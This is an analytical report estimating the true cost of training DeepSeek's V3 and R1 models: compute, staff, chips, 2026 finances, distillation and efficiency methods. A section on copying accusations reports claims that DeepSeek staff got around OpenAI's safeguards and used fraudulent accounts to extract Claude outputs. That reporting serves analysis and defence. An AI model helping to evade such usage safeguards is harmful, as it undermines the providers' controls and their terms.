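
DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. R1-Zero belongs in the total because DeepSeek cleaned up some of its answers and used them to train R1. Each run used 512 H800s, a quarter of the number that trained V3. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80. Together with generating the training examples, the two runs add about 5% to V3's GPU hours.

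In January 2025 Epoch AI had estimated R1's cost at about $1 million, more than three times the later figure. It had to guess how much text the model wrote during reinforcement learning. It inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt from the first version of the paper, and took 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts at each question from DeepSeek's earlier work. That makes 524 million attempts and about 2 trillion tokens. At roughly 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the total is 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips were used as efficiently as in pre-training.

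The revised paper shows that Epoch AI's estimate of the number of attempts was about 100 times too high. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question, or 5.3 million attempts in all. Epoch AI had warned that its batch size was the least certain part of the estimate and might be too high by a factor of 2. Its cost estimate for this stage was only about five times too high, because it had also greatly overestimated how busy the chips would be. If the attempts averaged 4,000 tokens, the chips ran at under 2% of their 16-bit peak, and if they averaged 8,000, at under 4%. Epoch AI had dismissed a utilisation of about 5% as unrealistic.

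Despite this low figure, the 198 hours in DeepSeek's table are plausible. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 attempts at a time, then split them into 16 groups and used one group for each training step. The 10,400 steps therefore needed 650 rounds of writing, or about 18 minutes per round. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read a lot of data from memory but do little arithmetic. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek's servers produced about 50 tokens a second for each user of R1. At that speed, an attempt of 32,768 tokens, the maximum for most of the run, takes 11 minutes, and one of 65,536 tokens, the maximum in the last part, takes 22. An average of 18 minutes is therefore reasonable if the chips spent much of each round waiting for the longest attempts to finish.

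On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the R1 paper's omission of compute details "is not an accident". They suspected that disclosure would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than it had publicly suggested, partly because creating the training examples takes so much computing power. DeepSeek's table doesn't support this. It shows that R1's training used 512 H800s for less than 12 days, and DeepSeek already had 2,048 of them for V3.

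The 5,000 GPU hours for the examples look low but possible. Epoch AI estimated that R1's 800,000 examples contained about 6.4 billion tokens. DeepSeek charged $0.30 to $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 around that time, so that much text would cost about $2,000 to $7,000 at those prices. The $10,000 in the table would also cover some extra answers, generated and then discarded because they were bad, but not many.

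Patel and colleagues could still be right that the whole R1 project took much more compute than the final runs. DeepSeek ran trials with the 30-billion-parameter model on A100s but did not report the GPU hours, so those trials could have cost a small fraction of the $294,000 or several times that amount.

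## What did the $5.6 million leave out?

The $5.6 million covers the use of 2,048 chips for 57 days. It excludes research and experiments, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives no estimate of their cost. The figure also leaves out salaries, data collection, and the hours DeepSeek's chips spent on other work. SemiAnalysis put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the headline figure, but only a small part of that money can have gone into V3. The evidence suggests that V3 cost roughly $30 million to $100 million in total, mostly for research compute and salaries.

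### Research compute

Developers usually test a new idea on small models and see how the results change as the models grow before committing a large cluster to a full-size model for two months. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, by a researcher who helps build open models at the institute Ai2, described the usual practice as thousands of runs, mostly on models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. It estimated that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute of the final training run, or about $11 million to $22 million at $2 a GPU hour.

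This is a practitioner's judgement, but arithmetic shows how small experiments could add up to that much. By the 6-FLOP rule and at the average speed of V3's chips, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 97 GPU hours and costs less than $200, so a thousand such runs would cost $0.2 million. Training a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $9,500 on 140 billion tokens and about $68,000 on a trillion. A thousand of the 140-billion-token runs would cost $9.5 million, more than V3's final run.

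Fine-tuning takes many attempts too. Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it settled on a recipe for its Tülu 3 model, and a cost table like DeepSeek's would include only the last one. If DeepSeek had made 1,000 attempts on the full-size model, its $10,000 for post-training would have become $10 million. It probably made most of its attempts on smaller models, but it hasn't said how many attempts it made.

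V3 builds on earlier research. As a language model writes, it stores data about every token so far, which takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, introduced a method called multi-head latent attention that reduces this stored data by about 93%. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing it. V2, V3 and R1 all use the method, so it is not obvious how much of its cost to assign to V3. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on text from an early version of its reasoning model, and the cost of making that model is not in the table either.

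DeepSeek did not report how many V3 runs failed before the final one, or how many GPU hours R1's trials on the 30-billion-parameter model used.

### How other companies divide their compute

Other companies' spending gives another way to estimate DeepSeek's research compute. Epoch AI began with press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI was spending $3 billion that year on training compute and another $1 billion on research compute, whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which put the research compute bought in 2024 at $2 billion and the total for research and development at $5 billion.

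Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced around that time. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric means of these ranges give about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The two-year assumption matters fairly little, since the share would be about 12% with one year and 8% with three.

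Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose how much they spent on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of the final training runs behind each company's models. They matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, because companies pay for the compute before the model comes out. They calculated the cost of the runs from FLOP, utilisation and the price of a GPU hour. Since they didn't know the exact utilisation or price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

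| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares for the two Chinese companies are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose final run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because MiniMax's total spending still includes its video research. Z.ai's share may be too high because the company disclosed only what it paid outside computing providers, and it also uses some of its own hardware.

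If these shares hold for V3, DeepSeek spent $25 million to $58 million on compute to develop the model, including $19 million to $52 million for research. The research estimate is mostly above Interconnects' range of $11 million to $22 million, perhaps because Interconnects counted only pre-training experiments.

DeepSeek's share could be higher or lower than these. Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. DeepSeek could copy a good deal, but it also developed much of V3's design itself.

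The size of DeepSeek's cluster allows a rough check. Its 2,048 chips provide 17.9 million GPU hours a year, which would cost $36 million at $2 an hour. V3's final run used 16% of that total. If DeepSeek had used the cluster for a year only on V3 and the experiments leading up to it, the final run's share would have been well within the range for the other three companies.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chips

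DeepSeek had more chips than the 2,048 that trained V3. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. The German technology site heise, in *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, gave SemiAnalysis's full count as 60,000 chips, made up of 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. Patel and colleagues estimated the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million, excluding salaries.

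Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The news site heise suggested that he had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H20. Nvidia made the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules. The difference matters because the H20 has far less computing power than the H100 but more memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

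SemiAnalysis based its estimates on its own commercial model of the chip market, so outsiders can't easily check them. Interconnects cited a much lower estimate, equivalent to about 20,000 A100s. The H100s are especially hard to count, because the United States had banned their export to China and DeepSeek would have had to get them on the grey market. Patel and colleagues were confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, so the total could be much less than $1.6 billion. They also mentioned orders for many more H20s, and it isn't clear how many of the 50,000 chips had arrived when DeepSeek trained V3.

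Even if the count is right, many of the chips were used for other work. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared them for trading, research, training and serving users. The chips were also in several places, which makes it hard to combine them for one training run. It's also unclear which company paid for them. The Information reported that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth before its first outside funding. The estimate doesn't contradict the headline figure, because a company with access to 50,000 chips can still train a model on 2,048 of them.

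### What the 2026 fundraising revealed

After DeepSeek began seeking outside money in 2026, the press reported some of its finances. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people who knew the company's financial data. The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* gave the losses from the same report, and 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) gave the spending on infrastructure (server rental, chips and other computing equipment). The 2025 revenue below is a tenth of the 2026 figure, and the dollar amounts use each year's exchange rate.

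| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan ($7 million) | 475 million yuan ($71 million) |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan ($130 million) | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) | 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) |

In the 2026 figures, infrastructure spending was 11 billion yuan, 15 times the loss. A company that buys chips normally spreads their price in its accounts over the years it uses them, so most of that spending had probably not yet been counted in the loss. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warned readers not to calculate the loss directly from revenue and infrastructure spending, which are different kinds of figure.

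Revenue and loss give an idea of total costs. A company that earned about $7 million and lost $130 million had costs of about $136 million, assuming it had little other income. For 2025, that total would include salaries, research, the year's share of the cost of the chips DeepSeek owned, and the cost of serving a newly world-famous chatbot.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is hard to reconcile with that total. Spread over four years, $1.6 billion of servers and $944 million of operating costs come to $636 million a year, almost five times DeepSeek's apparent costs. Either the estimate was much too high, or High-Flyer or Liang paid most of the expense outside DeepSeek's accounts. Interconnects had guessed that running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million a year, which is also far above its apparent costs.

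These figures are for the year after V3, and DeepSeek's 2024 costs are unknown. But it had far fewer users before R1, so it probably didn't spend much more than $136 million in 2024 unless someone else covered part of its costs. On that budget, the V3 project could have cost many times the headline $5.6 million, but not billions.

The 2026 figures also show that a low price need not be a subsidy. DeepSeek's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 82.9% on sales to developers and 44.6% overall. Gross margin excludes research and training, so a company can have a high one and still make a loss. DeepSeek earned this margin before it raised its prices in August 2026. Until then, its main model, V4-Pro, cost $0.87 per million output tokens, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. These figures don't settle whether DeepSeek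 sold R1 at cost in January 2025, as Patel and colleagues believed.

DeepSeek now spends much more. By September 2026 its sales were running at $1 billion a year, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, and in October it raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Its annualized infrastructure spending in the first seven months of 2026 was about $2.8 billion. That is about an eighteenth of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had committed to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The accounts do not identify the chips that the money bought. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, despite the American export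 ban.

### Renting chips and buying them

The headline figure includes a share of the hardware cost through the rental price of $2 an hour, so the common claim that it ignores hardware is wrong.

The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost $61 million at $30,000 each, the market price that Interconnects gave for an H100. That is 11 times the headline figure, without servers or buildings. Over four years the chips provide about 72 million GPU hours, so the purchase price comes to $0.86 an hour. Electricity adds very roughly $0.11 an hour for each chip, based on Interconnects' estimate of over $10 million a year for a cluster of 10,000 chips or more. The rest of the $2 an hour has to cover servers, network, building, maintenance, idle time and profit.

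V3's final run used 2.788 million GPU hours. At $0.86 per hour, the run's share of the chips' purchase price is $2.4 million, which the $5.576 million already includes. Adding the full $61 million purchase price would count that $2.4 million twice and also charge V3 for almost four years in which the chips could do other work.

SemiAnalysis's larger figures lead to a similar result. If the $944 million covers four years and all 60,000 chips run throughout, servers and operation together cost $1.21 per GPU hour. This is an average over chips of very different quality, and chips are idle some of the time. Still, $2.5 billion in total costs is compatible with a price of $2 an hour.

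The $5.6 million figure leaves out all the time the chips spent on other work, including the experiments that made V3 possible. It also leaves out the difficulty of getting a cluster. A buyer has to pay for the whole chip, not just 57 days of use, and a company that owns chips may not be willing to rent out 2,048 of them, linked by a fast network, for only two months. If the shortest lease were a year, the bill at the same hourly rate would be $36 million, even if the tenant trained one model and then left the chips idle.

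A rental price also leaves out the freedom to experiment that comes with owning chips. DeepSeek's researchers could start an experiment without first arguing for the money, and its job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of chips without usage limits, according to Patel and colleagues. A newcomer with $5.6 million and a copy of the V3 report would have lacked the cluster and the people who knew how to run it.

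### Staff and data

The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total staff at about 150. If pay and related costs averaged $100,000 to $300,000 per person, 139 people would cost $14 million to $42 million a year, several times the cost of renting the chips.

Patel and colleagues also reported that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million a year. This can't have been typical. If all 139 people had earned that much, their pay alone would have totaled $181 million, well above the company's apparent costs for all of 2025.

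The cost of data is harder to estimate because DeepSeek hasn't published what it spent to collect and clean the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's training text. Part of that cost was computing, which belongs with research compute, and part was the time of staff already included in the estimate above. Any use of text from other companies' models is a separate issue.

Labelled examples seem to have been cheap, at least for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, human annotators checked some of the model's written reasoning, but DeepSeek used its own models for much of the judging. To train R1 to give helpful answers, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 compare each pair four times. It also used 106,000 answers labelled as safe or unsafe. Even if people wrote all those labels, at one minute each, the work would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year for one person.

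Putting the estimates together gives a range for V3 as a project:

| Cost | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU hours at $2 |
| Research compute | $11 million to $52 million | Interconnects' lowest multiple; OpenAI's share of spending on final runs |
| Staff for one year | $14 million to $42 million | 139 people at $100,000 to $300,000 |
| Buying and labelling data | unknown, probably small | R1's labelled examples |
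| Total, without data | $31 million to $100 million | |

The range is wide, and some of the choices behind it are arbitrary. Many of the 139 authors must have spent part of the year on V2 or R1, which would lower V3's share, while including research from before 2024 would raise it. The top of the range is still below DeepSeek's apparent costs for 2025, as expected for one of the company's several projects.

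### American companies leave out the same costs

A total of $31 million to $100 million is 6 to 18 times the headline figure. Other developers normally leave out the same things when they publish a training cost, so the gap doesn't make the headline figure unusual.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to the published figures collected in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments. At $2 an hour that is $4.2 million, less than V3's $5.6 million, yet OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 alone. The same guide lists about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

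Larger American models cost more on the same basis. Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU hours to train, according to Interconnects. At $2 an hour, that comes to $62 million, 11 times V3's cost. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, and pointed out that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its only expense.

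The omissions mislead people when they compare one company's final run with another company's whole budget. OpenAI's $5 billion budget is about 900 times V3's $5.6 million, but GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million, which is only about 70 times as much as V3's. Most of that gap exists because OpenAI built GPT-4.5 to be a much larger model.

Comparing only final runs removes most of the problem, but companies may still differ in how much research they do for each run. Suppose DeepSeek's final runs took 22.6% of its compute spending, as MiniMax's did, while OpenAI's took 9.6%. Then OpenAI would have spent 2.4 times as much as DeepSeek on total compute for every dollar of final training, and a comparison of final runs would understate DeepSeek's advantage by that factor. If DeepSeek needed more experiments per run than OpenAI, the comparison would overstate the advantage.

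## Did DeepSeek learn from stronger models, and does that change the cost?

Comparing two companies' final training runs can still mislead if one of them got part of its training text from the other's model. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. DeepSeek openly distilled V3 from one of its own reasoning models. It also acknowledged that V3's web data contained text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI and others make the more serious accusation that DeepSeek deliberately collected the outputs of American models to train on.

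Counting DeepSeek's own teacher model would add roughly 5% to the reported training cost. Deliberately copying stronger models could have saved more, mainly on research that the reported cost excludes, but there is too little public evidence to show how much.

### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In the 2015 method, the model in training (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible answer. With language models the procedure is usually simpler. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the written answers and fine-tunes the student on them.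 This works even when another company owns the teacher, because any paying customer receives the text.

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

Distillation saves compute because the student can skip most of the search for good answers, which the teacher's owner has already done. Reinforcement learning gives a model one score per attempt, even if the attempt is 6,000 tokens long, and many attempts fail. A distilled example gives the student a target for every token, and the developer has already removed the failed attempts. For about 600,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones.

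In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek measured the difference by training Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in two ways. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1, with no reinforcement learning. It also fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the same examples. Of the benchmarks below, MATH-500 tests mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

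| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

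The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, and even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat that larger model on the AIME. The smallest model's gains were uneven. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science and programming. Part of its strength in mathematics came from its base model, which Alibaba had specialised in the subject.

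The fine-tuning was also very cheap. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. At the average speed of V3's chips, the 6-FLOP rule gives 1,300 to 2,000 GPU hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, or $2,700 to $4,000. DeepSeek didn't report the GPU hours of the reinforcement learning run, but R1-Zero, which had about as many training steps, the same number of attempts per step and a similar number of active parameters, cost $202,000. The Qwen model is easier to run, so its reinforcement learning may have cost less, but still many times as much as distillation.

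The $4,000 was enough only because other training runs had cost millions. The final runs behind R1, including V3's, cost about $5.9 million. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. For the model with 32 billion parameters, that means about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the same rule gives for V3's pre-training.

### V3's own teacher

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* an internal R1 model supplied the reasoning data. That model must have been an earlier version of R1, because the released R1 builds on V3's base model and came out a month after V3. The earlier version may have had a smaller base model, since DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on models with 32 billion and 230 billion parameters, but the company hasn't said.

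The internal R1 model's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or code, on both ordinary answers and R1's answers. It used reinforcement learning to blend the two styles, then selected good answers from the specialists as training examples for V3. For writing and simple questions, the older V2.5 wrote the answers and people checked them.

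To test the method, DeepSeek fine-tuned V2.5 with and without the distilled examples. The examples raised its score from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench. The average mathematics answer also grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens, which made the model more expensive to run. DeepSeek didn't publish the same comparison for V3, but it credited distillation with much of V3's lead in mathematics.

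The headline figure leaves out the cost of this teacher. If the teacher cost as much as R1's final training, including it would raise the figure by $294,000, or about 5%. Including the specialists would raise it further.

DeepSeek applied this distillation after pre-training, so it can't explain why the base model was good. V3's base model scored 87.1 on MMLU and 61.6 on the MATH test, against 84.4 and 49.0 for the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

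### OpenAI's text in the web data

In the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and acknowledged that V3's base model may have gained knowledge from other models this way. But it said it had used only ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. It also said it had not intentionally added text generated by OpenAI's models during the cooldown, the last part of pre-training, when developers often use their best material.

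Any company that collected web pages in 2023 or 2024 would have picked up some text of this kind, so it can't explain much of V3's advantage over models of about the same age.

The dates also limit what V3 could have learned. DeepSeek says V3's knowledge ends in July 2024, and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until that September. So the OpenAI answers in V3's data must have come from older models, which wrote much shorter solutions. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens on a set of competition problems, about a tenth of R1's average.

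This text may have helped R1 more than V3, because reinforcement learning depends on a base model that already guesses well. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* suggested that other models' outputs in the web data might be one reason V3's base model guessed well.

DeepSeek ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1, so it can't have been trained on o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were published after DeepSeek's base model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce some reasoning skill without text from a reasoning model. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and the experiment doesn't show how much V3's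 base model learned from ordinary answers by OpenAI's models.

### The accusations of deliberate copying

According to Gizmodo, soon after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, accused DeepSeek of training R1 by studying another model's outputs, including its reasoning steps.

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. It relied on statements from American AI companies, which compete with DeepSeek. OpenAI, the most specific of them, told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing. It also said that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of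 accounts under aliases.

The similar phrasing is weak evidence. DeepSeek deliberately shaped R1's style by having human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning to sound conversational, then having a language model rewrite more in the same way. Text from OpenAI's models on the web could also have left familiar phrases in V3. The claims about accounts and extracted reasoning would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI published the records behind them.

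The 2026 statements mostly concern later models. On 12 February OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract outputs from American models. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), the purpose was to train the next generation of R1. Outputs collected for R1's successor can't have made V3 or R1 cheaper.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these exchanges, about 1%, compared with over 13 million for MiniMax and over 3.4 million for Moonshot.

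The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific DeepSeek researchers. Some requests were for step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which a developer could use as training examples for a reasoning model. Others used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, or to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

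Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, but the attribution is specific enough to take seriously. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and named no model that benefited. The exchanges could have come before R1 or a year after it, which makes their effect on cost hard to judge.

In an April 2026 memo, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese and other foreign companies of distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The same month, Yusuf Mahmood told Congress in written testimony that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and that its own paper described using external data to improve the model. The paper doesn't support the claim of an attack. DeepSeek acknowledged OpenAI's text on the web, but it said its own models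 produced R1's reasoning examples, and that people rewrote and checked some of them.

### DeepSeek's denial

DeepSeek's researchers denied the accusation about R1 during the journal Nature's peer review of the paper. They told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a September 2025 Nature news story.

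Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial as convincing as any that could appear in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, a referee at the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no examples from OpenAI models. But he thought R1's method was probably good enough without them, based on the results of other laboratories' attempts to replicate it.

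Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but not that it didn't copy. The denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, while OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of using those models to grade answers and filter data.

Outsiders can't check the denial against the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number and type of R1's training questions but few of their sources. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an essay by an AI governance researcher, compares this omission to describing a chemical experiment without naming the reagents. DeepSeek gave R1's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data to the referees and promised to publish it, but the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* has "xxx" in place of the data's address.

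### How much could distillation have saved?

Learning from stronger models could have saved only a little on R1's final training, which cost $294,000 in total. R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the AIME after $202,000 of training, which DeepSeek says included no reasoning examples to copy. If that is wrong, and R1 would have needed ten times as much training without help from OpenAI's models, R1 would have cost $2.9 million, and V3 and R1 together about $8.5 million instead of $5.9 million.

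At o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, buying as much text as R1's 800,000 training examples contain would have cost about $260,000, nearly as much as R1's entire final training. A few thousand examples to start the training would have cost far less, but DeepSeek could also make those itself with R1-Zero.

Distillation could have lowered V3's cost substantially only by reducing the cost of pre-training, which accounts for 96% of the headline figure. Copying text in bulk is unlikely to have done this. One percent of V3's pre-training data is 148 billion tokens. To supply that much at 1,000 tokens per answer, DeepSeek would have needed 148 million answers, about nine times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to all three companies combined.

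Using a stronger model to choose text is more plausible. A developer can have the model grade a sample of web pages, train a small program to predict the grades, and use that program to filter trillions of tokens. A modest number of requests to the stronger model could improve the whole training set, and a model usually needs less text if the text is better. OpenAI's claim about filtered training data fits this method, though OpenAI didn't tell the committee which DeepSeek model the data was for. No public test measures the effect, but as an illustration, if such filtering had let DeepSeek train on a fifth fewer tokens, V3 would have cost about $6.9 million without it.

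The larger saving would probably have been in research. A company that can use a strong model to grade answers, clean data and supply examples needs fewer experiments and less human labour. V3's research compute cost perhaps $11 million to $52 million, so cutting it by a quarter would save about $3 million to $13 million. The headline figure excludes research spending, whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

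Two disclosures would narrow these estimates. OpenAI could publish the dates and volumes of the requests it attributes to DeepSeek, which would show whether they came early enough to help V3 or R1. DeepSeek could publish its training data, so that someone could train a smaller model with and without the suspect text and compare the results. Without such evidence, Toner's overall judgement is reasonable. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thought they benefited somewhat, but she doubted that distillation was the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. She also warned against assuming that their progress comes only from theft.

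### The price of catching up

Suppose a company spends $100 million on research and training to build the first model that can do some task, then sells access to it. A second company buys $1 million worth of answers from that model, spends $4 million on training, and gets a model that does the task equally well. The $5 million is a true cost, but it doesn't mean that AI methods have become 20 times more efficient. Without the first company's model, the second company would have had to do much of the $100 million of work itself.

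Savings that depend on copying a stronger model aren't algorithmic progress. For example, the $4,000 spent fine-tuning the distilled Qwen model shows how cheaply a company could approach R1's level once R1 existed, but we can learn very little from it about the cost of building R1.

A student also tends to stay behind its teacher. None of DeepSeek's six distilled models matched R1 on any of the tests above. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the students further, but that requires more compute, which the student's developer has to pay for. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

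The gap can be hard to see in published scores. Kratsios warned in his memo that distilled products may appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, for example, would look far better than GPT-4o if judged only on the mathematics results.

Matching an existing model is cheaper than developing the first one, even without distillation. OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length before answering, so DeepSeek knew this was possible before it released R1. It could also read other companies' papers and avoid some of their failed experiments. V3 reached roughly the level of GPT-4o seven months after OpenAI released that model. V3's reported $5.6 million training cost is therefore the cost of catching up, even if DeepSeek never deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers.

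## How much algorithmic progress did DeepSeek-V3 show?

DeepSeek benefited from following others, but V3's methods were also better than those of most 2024 models. Training V3 took an eleventh of the GPU hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 beat Llama on most tests. The difference in GPU hours overstates the progress, because Llama used a lot of compute for its level of performance. V3's savings over more efficient models were smaller, roughly what a year or so of progress at the usual pace would have produced.

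### Methods that improve the model for the same arithmetic

V3's most important method is mixture of experts. Other researchers had built such models years earlier, usually with fewer and larger experts, and DeepSeek was already using many small ones in V2. Each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers chooses eight of 256 experts for each token. A layer could instead choose two of 64 experts, each four times as large, with as many parameters and as much arithmetic. But choosing eight of 256 allows about 410 trillion combinations, compared with 2,016 for two of 64, so the network can match the combination to the token much more closely. V3 also uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, down from 9% in V2.

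These models are prone to routing collapse. An expert that gets more tokens early on learns faster, so the routing step sends it still more, and the other experts learn little. The other chips also sit idle while the chips that hold the popular experts finish their work. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse, because training then favors balance over good predictions.

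DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the routing step picks, but not how much weight their answers get. After each training step, the program lowered the bonus of overused experts by 0.001 and raised that of underused ones by the same amount. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

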